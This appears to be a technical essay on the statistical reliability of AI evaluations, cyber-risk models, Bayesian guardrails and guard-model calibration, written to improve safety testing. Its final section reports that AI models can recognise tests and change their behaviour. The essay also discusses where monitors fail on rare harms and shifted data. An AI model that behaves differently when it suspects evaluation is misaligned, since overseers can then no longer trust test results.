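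The coding interval is also too narrow as a forecast. The first example pools 1,257 coding questions from two benchmarks. The paper's second example separates them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the weaker system on DS-1000, scores about 37% there. The pooled score of 47% then implies about 86% on the other benchmark. The interval of 44–49% describes only this mix of questions and contains neither benchmark's score.

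### What the priors do

The first example gives σ a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which assumes the domains are very similar. The coding and reasoning scores differ by 1.78 on the log-odds scale. Under that prior, the chance of a gap this large is less than one in a million.

Each domain has enough data to override the prior for its own score, but σ has to be learned from only two domains. By a rough normal approximation, a prior ten times as wide would more than double the width of the interval for μ, the average across domains. Plotting data simulated from the prior, as Luettgau and colleagues recommend, should reveal the mismatch between the prior and the real data. Ordinary SBC would almost never simulate two domains as different as the real ones, so posterior SBC would be the better test of the inference engine here.

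Priors matter more in small evaluations. The paper uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the log-odds of the overall score. Suppose an evaluator applies it to a single dangerous behaviour whose true rate is 3%, and sees no cases in ten trials. The 95% interval would run from about 4% to 38%, which excludes the true rate. With a uniform prior, it would run from 0.2% to 28%. A correct engine with the normal prior would still pass SBC, because rates as low as 3% are very rare under that prior.

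SBC would be cheap for these models, at less than three hours for 1,000 datasets if each fit takes ten seconds.

### When two systems count as equal

Luettgau and colleagues propose that, in the last step, evaluators conclude that two AI systems perform differently if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and equally if one interval lies entirely inside the other. They treat partial overlap as inconclusive.

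The rule for equality can fail badly when one system has little data. Suppose system A answers 840 of 1,000 questions correctly and system B answers 3 of 5. With uniform priors, A's interval is about 82–86% and B's is 22–88%. A's interval lies inside B's, so the systems count as equal under the rule, although B could be 60 points worse. Collecting less data on B would make this result more likely.

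The rule for declaring two systems different has the opposite weakness, because it misses some clear differences. If two scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, while an ordinary test detects a difference at 2.8. It is safer to compute the posterior of the difference itself. The evaluator can then call two systems equal only if nearly all of that posterior lies within a margin chosen in advance, such as two percentage points. HiBayES already produces the posterior draws needed for this.

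### Evaluations of agents

The third example in the paper is closest to current safety testing. Four AI systems attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for agents that use tools, about ten times at every reasoning-effort setting. On most tasks, a system either always succeeded or always failed. A binomial model that allows too little variation between tasks can't reproduce this pattern, so Luettgau and colleagues also fitted a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. This model scored better on a measure that approximates predictive accuracy on new data.

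This is a useful check for misspecification, but the paper also uses it as evidence that reasoning effort matters. The winning model differs from the null model by both including reasoning effort and allowing the extra variation, and a fair test would change only one of these. The paper also describes the null model as ignoring task difficulty, but the model's equation has a term for it, so a reader can't tell from the paper which version the software fitted.

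Two of the four systems ran at only one reasoning setting, so their data contain no information about the effect of more reasoning. The software still returns an interval for each system's effect, centred near zero because the prior is centred there. A reader who saw only the plot could mistake these intervals for evidence that more reasoning makes no difference.

The same five researchers returned to these questions in July 2026 at ICML's *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026), a workshop at a machine-learning conference. Their *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods:

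- Ordinary confidence intervals.
- A bootstrap over items, which repeatedly resamples the individual results and recomputes the score.
- A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results.
- Hierarchical Bayesian models fitted with HiBayES.

The researchers found that the first two methods, which ignore the grouping, can produce spurious differences between AI systems. The cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed, while the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

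Stable estimates are valuable when each attempt is expensive, but they can still be inaccurate. For example, an engine that ignored the data and returned the prior would be perfectly stable. Measuring accuracy would require simulated evaluations with known success rates, but neither such a test nor simulation-based calibration (SBC) appears in the abstract.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) tests its method on synthetic data with known true values. It computes its posterior with a formula like the one for Beta(4, 98), so it needs no sampler. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group similar prompts and model their dependence, which reduced the average error by between 4% and 73%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a mostly non-Bayesian package, and says that it does not yet report validation of the package's intervals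 for repeated runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the randomness of repeated attempts from differences between tasks. This distinction matters most when all the failures occur on one task.

### A risk model built from expert estimates

Murray and colleagues, a group led by researchers at the non-profit organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each one, they estimate the expected yearly damage as

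attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues represent each attack scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step does, such as gaining access and stealing data, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. The estimates depend on the hardest task an AI system can solve on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The "state of the art" setting describes AI systems from October 2025, so it is out of date.

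The path from an expert to a published interval has four stages:

1. An expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lies between them. After a group discussion, the expert revises these numbers.
2. Software fits a distribution to them. Probabilities get a beta distribution. Quantities such as the number of attackers get a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m, a highest value b, and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6.
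3. The software picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies them.
4. It repeats this many times. The draws from all the experts together form the published distribution.

This is forward Monte Carlo sampling. There is no posterior to approximate and no chain that might fail to converge, so R-hat and the usual form of SBC don't apply, but errors can still enter at every stage.

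Most of the checks that Murray and colleagues report are on the inputs. A specialist reviewed each baseline model, which assumes no useful help from AI, and one expert looked for implausible values among the simulated estimates. The main text doesn't give the number of Monte Carlo draws, describe any tests of the sampling code, or report how closely the fitted distributions match the experts' numbers. A beta distribution has only two parameters, so it can't always match a best guess and both ends of a range. For example, one that peaks at 50% is symmetric, so it can't match an expert's best guess of 50% and range of 40% to 90%.

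### Human and simulated experts

Of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine provided estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 using five invented expert personas, and they tested this method on the ransomware scenario.

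The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 54% lower, the total would be about a tenth as large. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated experts', in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

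Neither group's estimates are known to be correct. The human experts differed greatly in whether they widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, and another gave identical estimates for every benchmark task. With nine experts, one can also dominate the average. If eight expect a loss of $10 million and one expects $500 million, the mean is about $64 million.

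In two scenarios, the model's estimate of total risk fell when attackers gained access to AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' reasoning that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the shape of the ranges they gave. Suppose the baseline PERT distribution for a quantity runs from 2 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, which gives a mean of 23.7. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but gives a range of 5 to 20, the mean drops to 10.8, so the estimated risk falls by more than half even though the expert predicted no change.

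A metamorphic test would separate this effect from a real one by giving an estimator a description of an AI system that doesn't help attackers and checking that the final risk equals the baseline. When the researchers plotted their results, they noticed that the simulated experts' risk totals sometimes fell as the tasks got harder. This violates a similar rule: an AI system that can solve a harder task can also solve the easier ones, so the risk should not fall.

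### One draw or ten

Sampling one expert at a time preserves each expert's general optimism or pessimism. Suppose one expert gives every step of a ten-step attack a 90% chance of success and another gives every step 50%. Picking one expert for the whole attack gives an average success rate of 17.5%. If a programmer moved that choice inside the loop over steps, the program would pick an expert again at each step, and the average would be 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%.

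The same kind of mistake can occur within one expert's estimates. Suppose an expert's uncertainty about each of ten required steps follows Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 80%. The code can draw ten separate probabilities or use one draw for every step:

```
ten draws:  p = beta(8, 2, size = (n, 10));  success = product of each row
one draw:   p = beta(8, 2, size = n);        success = p to the power 10
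```

With ten independent draws, the expected success rate is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107. With one shared draw, it is the average of p¹⁰, which for this distribution is

(8 × 9)/(18 × 19) = 0.211

The shared draw gives a higher average because a high value of p raises the chance of success at all ten steps together. The right version depends on why the expert is uncertain. If the expert is unsure how good the defenders are, and this affects every step equally, the shared draw is right, and using ten separate draws gives about half the correct risk. With 1,000 attacks a year and $100,000 of damage per success, the estimated annual loss would be $10.7 million instead of $21.1 million.

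The error in the interval is larger. The middle 90% of success rates runs from 0.4% to 66% with the shared draw, but only from about 4% to 21% with ten draws. Someone using the ten-draw interval to plan for a bad case would underestimate the success rate by a factor of three.

Neither version would trigger a warning, and both average 80% for every step, so both would pass a test of each step separately. This Monte Carlo error is like that of an inference engine that gets each unknown right but omits the correlation between them. Murray and colleagues' network links an expert's factors only through the benchmark score, so the result leaves out any other common cause of that expert's errors.

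### Software error against input error

More draws reduce only the sampling error in such a model. The human experts' distribution of total risk had such a long tail that its mean lay above the upper quartile. The same is true of a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5, and an estimate of its mean from 10,000 draws has a standard error of 2.9%. The table compares this sampling error with the other errors.

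| Source of error | Example | Effect of 100 times as many draws |
|---|---|---|
| Too few draws | A standard error of 2.9% | Falls to 0.29% |
| Separate draws for steps that share a cause | 10.7% instead of 21.1% | None |
| A narrower range around the same best guess | A mean of 10.8 instead of 23.7 | None |
| Each step depends only on the one before it | 4.5% instead of 17.4% | None |
| Human and simulated experts disagree | More than tenfold in total risk | None |

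The fourth row shows a structural error. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. Multiplying these chances gives the exact chance of completing every step if an attacker can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones and the experts take that into account. The product can be far too low if the experts consider only the previous step. Suppose attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time against the weak half of targets and 30% of the time against the strong half. The true chance of completing ten steps is 17.4%, because an attacker who has completed several steps is probably facing a weak target and, after nine, almost certainly is. An expert who considers only the previous step answers 60% for the first step and 75% for each later one, which gives a product of only 4.5%.

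Murray and colleagues list other structural limits of the model. It leaves out how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks, doesn't represent partial success, and relies on experts to allow for rare catastrophic losses in their averages. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system.

Since disagreement between experts can be tenfold, a team with limited time would probably gain more from better estimates than from perfect code. But there are good reasons to test the software as well. Readers can see the disagreement in the published results, whereas a factor of two from a sampling mistake would be hidden inside it. The same code also produces the totals for both the human and the simulated experts, so comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal the mistake. And the tests are cheap, because the correct answer is often known:

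- Replace every distribution with a fixed number. The result must equal the product worked out by hand.
- Multiply the means of one expert's factors. If the draws are independent, the simulated average must match this product.
- Run ten steps with Beta(8, 2). The answer must be 0.107 or 0.211, depending on the intended dependence. Even 100 draws are enough to tell that the version with separate draws is not producing 0.211.
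- Raise one step's probability and keep everything else the same. The average risk must not fall.

None of these tests requires better data about cyberattacks, and together they would take an afternoon.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They call the results illustrative and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. They hope that publishing specific figures will help experts pinpoint their disagreements.

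Comparisons are safer when an error affects both sides equally, but a mistake about the dependence between steps may not. Suppose the baseline probability of success at each of the ten steps follows a Beta(6, 4) distribution, with a mean of 60%, and AI raises it to Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 80%. With shared draws, the chance of a successful attack rises from 3.3% to 21.1%, a factor of 6.5. With separate draws, it rises from 0.6% to 10.7%, a factor of 18. Changing the line of code from shared to separate draws therefore roughly halves the estimated risk with AI and nearly triples the estimated effect of AI.

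## How reliable the probabilities behind AI monitors and guardrails are

A monitor or guardrail judges each message or action while an AI system runs. People can debate the few figures from a risk model before they act, but often nobody looks at the number behind a monitor's or guardrail's decision. In today's systems, that number is usually a score from a neural network trained on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. Guardrails that compute a posterior probability of harm so far exist only in mathematical work and small experiments.

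*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that monitors are now commonly language models that read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Guard models, which filter prompts and responses, are also language models. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026), existing guard models read the conversation and predict a single verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". The probability that the network gives to "unsafe" serves as the score. This calculation uses no explicit prior or sampler, so R-hat and simulation-based calibration (SBC) don't apply, and the scores can only be checked by comparing them with the truth. A posterior probability of harm, by contrast, can contain any of the errors described in earlier sections.

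### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of candidate theories about the world. Each theory assigns a probability to every possible observation and to harm from every possible action. Each also has a prior weight, which becomes a posterior weight after updating on the data.

Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete old files from a server, and harm means a permanent loss of data. Three theories started with equal prior weights:

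| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight if the engine counts the data twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups are complete | 90% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Backups have small gaps | 8% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Backups stopped months ago | 2% | 60% | 0.05% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posterior, is 1.45%. A guardrail that rejects actions above 5% would therefore approve the deletion, even though it would probably cause harm if the third theory were true. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues use the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories. They rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior weight and keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the third theory is excluded, so the highest probability of harm is 2% and the guardrail approves the deletion. Lowering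 α to 0.01 keeps the third theory, which raises the highest probability to 60%, and the guardrail rejects the deletion.

The main result is an inequality:

P(harm | true theory, data, action) ≤ max P(harm | theory, data, action)

where the maximum runs over the plausible theories. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds at every step and for every action. The list of theories must be countable and must include the true one, with a prior weight above zero. α must be smaller than δ times that prior weight, and the posterior weights must be exact. The observations don't have to be independent. If they are, and all come from one fixed distribution, a simpler bound uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm (here the third). That bound holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't say how much is enough.

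The condition on α is hard to check, because nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a toy problem in which an agent chooses among ten options with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a set limit causes an explosion. The problem has 1,024 theories with equal prior weights, so a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averages over the theories.

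When α was large, the bound exceeded the true probability of harm more often than the theorem requires, but mostly on mild actions. When an action's true probability of harm was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated it. Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. The paper notes that 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of harm have a 93% chance of causing it at least once.

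The weights also need to be exact. The last column of the table shows the result if the engine counts the data twice, as the failure-rate program did when its likelihood line was repeated. With α = 0.01, only the first theory is then plausible, and the guardrail's figure falls from 60% to 0.1%. The fault is worse here than in an ordinary estimate because the bound depends on theories with little weight, and double counting shrinks those weights most.

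### A margin for approximation error

A computer can go through 1,024 theories one by one, but a useful guardrail would have to consider vastly more. The 2024 paper lists the effect of approximation error among its open problems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) returns to this problem and proposes a neural network trained to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data would distinguish facts from claims, so that "the backups are complete" and "an engineer wrote that the backups are complete" are separate statements. The guardrail would withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. The paper gives requirements for this design and arguments for its safety, but leaves much of the engineering unresolved.

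The paper considers the objection that exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable. It replies that the accuracy guarantees hold in the limit of enough data and computation, and that until then the guardrail should keep a safety margin proportional to the approximation error. For example, if the limit on the probability of harm is 1% and the largest likely gap between the network's probability and the exact posterior is 0.2 percentage points, the guardrail approves only actions for which the network's probability of harm is below 0.8%. If the largest likely gap is 1 point or more, the guardrail can't approve any action.

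The arithmetic is sound, but it needs a value for ε, the network's error relative to the exact posterior. The paper describes this error as "controlled by compute" and leaves quantifying it to future work. Measuring it directly would require the exact posterior, which nobody can compute. A developer could measure ε on small artificial worlds where enumeration or guaranteed bounds give the answer, and then assume that it is no larger in the real world. The developer could also run simulation-based calibration, but that gives an average over simulated cases, and the margin has to hold for the specific action being evaluated.

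Even in theory, the margin doesn't cover every query, because the paper assumes only that the error stays within ε with high probability. It also accepts that the network may be overconfident on rare queries. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of queries are within the margin, a tester would need to check about 3,000 random queries against known exact answers and find none outside it. Even after passing that test, a system that handles a million queries a day could have 1,000 outside the margin daily.

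Rare harms raise a further difficulty, because ε is a difference between probabilities while the guardrail compares log-odds. If releasing an answer triples the chance of a catastrophe from 1 to 3 in a million, the log-odds rise by 1.1, which a strict guardrail should detect. But an error of 0.1 percentage points is 1,000 in a million, which would hide the change.

The paper's main safety theorem doesn't fill this gap. It bounds the probability that training produces a network whose errors combine to let a serious harm through, but it doesn't cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The bound is the product of two quantities that Bengio and colleagues say can't be directly computed in practice. In one illustration, a harm requires 10,000 wrong safety judgments, each with a probability of 1%. If the errors were independent, the probability of all of them would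 be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call this a heuristic, and it would fail if the errors shared a cause, as in the ten-step attack. If one network in 100 had a fault that made it underrate that kind of harm every time, the probability would be 1%.

### Why rare harms are harder to check

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical reactor, and harm means a temperature above 110°C. For a proposed action, the correct predictive distribution is normal with a mean of 80°C and a standard deviation of 10°C. The limit is three standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of harm is 0.00135. An inference engine that makes the standard deviation 10% too small would place the limit 3.33 standard deviations above the mean and give a probability of 0.00043, about a third of the true figure. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 would then approve the action when it should reject it. Yet the engine's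 90% intervals would contain the true temperature 86% of the time.

The same fault does more damage further out:

| Distance of the limit from the mean | True probability of harm | Reported probability | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.023 | 0.013 | 1.7 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.00135 | 0.00043 | 3.1 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.000032 | 0.0000044 | 7.2 |
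| 5 standard deviations | 0.00000029 | 0.000000014 | 21 |

A 5% error in variance, as in the discussion of Stan's biased sampler, lowers the coverage of 90% intervals only to 89.1%, but it would halve the reported probability in the last row.

A coverage test with about 540 simulated datasets would reveal the 10% fault, but even perfect coverage would not show that the tail is right. Suppose the temperature follows a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, and the engine reports a normal distribution whose 90% interval has exactly the same ends. Coverage at that level is then the correct 90%. Beyond three of the engine's standard deviations, however, the reported probability is 0.135% and the true one is 0.89%. Beyond five, the reported probability is one in 3.5 million and the true one is about one in 680. The engine would also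 pass SBC if the simulator used the same normal distribution.

Checking the tail directly takes many more cases. With 99 draws per dataset, SBC has 100 possible ranks, so it can't separate a one-in-740 event from anything else in the top 1%. In 5,000 simulated cases, the engine with the narrow standard deviation would predict about 2 temperatures above the limit and about 7 would occur, which is just enough to raise suspicion. If the limit were five standard deviations away, it would take about 24 million cases to see seven temperatures above it. The sampler also produces few draws in the tail when it estimates the probability for a single action. Of 4,000 independent draws from the correct distribution, only about five would be above 110°C, so the estimated probability would have a standard error of 43% of its value.

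Passing a test of its 90% intervals is evidence that the software can support decisions that depend on the middle of the distribution. For a harm with a probability of one in a thousand or less, the reported probability depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail, which the test barely checks.

### How well monitor scores match the truth

Using learned scores avoids computing the intractable posterior, and testers can check the scores against labelled examples. They usually measure expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group predictions by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps.

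According to Lek and colleagues, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found guard models miscalibrated and overconfident on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. Lek and colleagues ran their own tests in 2026 on benchmarks held out of training. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest guard models, had an average calibration error of 13.8 percentage points. Their new model, LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the text fits each label, had an error of 8.8 points. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but it made many more mistakes with a stated confidence above 90%.

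An average error of 9 points is far too large for a threshold of 1%, and even a small average error can hide a serious error about rare cases. Suppose a guard model makes 1,000 decisions with 99.9% confidence and gets 10 of them wrong. Its calibration error is only 0.9 points, but mistakes are ten times as common as its confidence implies.

*ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard model to estimate risk using only the first few tokens of a response. Its calibration targets come from the output distributions of language models, so a low error means the guard matches those targets. The error doesn't measure whether the targets match the frequency of harm in real use.

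### When deployment differs from the test

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) measured how calibration changes on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained models to estimate the probability that a guardrail's decision is correct, for use where privacy rules stop people from reading the traffic. They trained each model on 12 safety datasets and tested it on a thirteenth, repeating this until every dataset had been held out. The three guardrails they studied were right in 58% to 69% of cases on average.

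The best of these models still had a calibration error of 20.6 points. It was better at ranking its decisions, giving a correct one a higher score than a wrong one about 78% of the time. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that such scores can help people choose which decisions to review, but that nobody should read them as estimates of accuracy in production. This comparison left out their most accurate evaluators, which were based on GPT-5.4, because they returned a verdict without a probability.

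Part of the loss can come simply from a change in how common unsafe content is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on social media posts of which 20% were unsafe, and then used when 35% are. If unsafe posts look the same as before and there are just more of them, the correction multiplies the odds in each score by

(0.35/0.65) ÷ (0.20/0.80) = 2.15

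Correcting for how common unsafe messages are can change a score of 50% to 68% and a score of 5% to 10%. The correction matters much more when half of the test set is unsafe but almost all real traffic is safe. LLaDA-Guard converts its measure of fit into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe messages are equally common. If only one message in 1,000 is unsafe, a score of 90% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.9%.

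According to the guide, Li and Yang showed that 50 labelled examples from the new setting can restore most of the lost calibration. This is encouraging for common problems, but if a harm occurs once in 1,000 cases, 50 random examples would include no instance of it about 95% of the time.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't need calibrated scores. Suppose a tester has 19 examples of harmful actions and sets the alarm threshold at the lowest score the monitor gave any of them. A new harmful action is equally likely to have any of the 20 possible ranks among these scores, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 5%. Ranks in SBC are uniform for the same reason. The guarantee holds for any monitor, although a poor one would need such a low threshold that it raised the alarm constantly.

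The argument assumes that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. A new type of harm, a new AI system or a change in users can break this assumption. Weighted versions of the method can correct for a change in the mix of cases if the tester knows how much more or less common each kind has become.

The guarantee is also an average over harmful actions. A monitor that misses half of a type making up 10% of harmful actions, but catches all the others, still meets a 5% target. Stricter targets require more examples, and guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1% takes at least 999 harmful ones. The method limits how often the monitor misses harmful actions, not the probability that an action it has approved is harmful.

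### Tests that the model recognises

All these estimates treat behaviour in tests as a sample of behaviour in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that AI systems can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but if it does, its behaviour in tests and its behaviour in deployment are no longer exchangeable.

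Suppose an AI system completes 100 trials without a failure and suspects it is being tested in 96 of them. With a uniform prior, the upper end of the 90% interval for its failure rate is 2.9% if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour. If it does, only the other four trials are evidence about how the system acts when it believes the situation is real, and the upper end is 45%. An exact inference engine would return either figure, depending on which trials the evaluator counted as relevant. The same problem affects a monitor whose threshold comes from test transcripts.

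Running more trials of the same kind would help only slowly, because at that rate of suspicion an evaluator would need about 2,500 trials to collect 100 in which the system suspected nothing. Those 100 might also be unusual in other ways. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.
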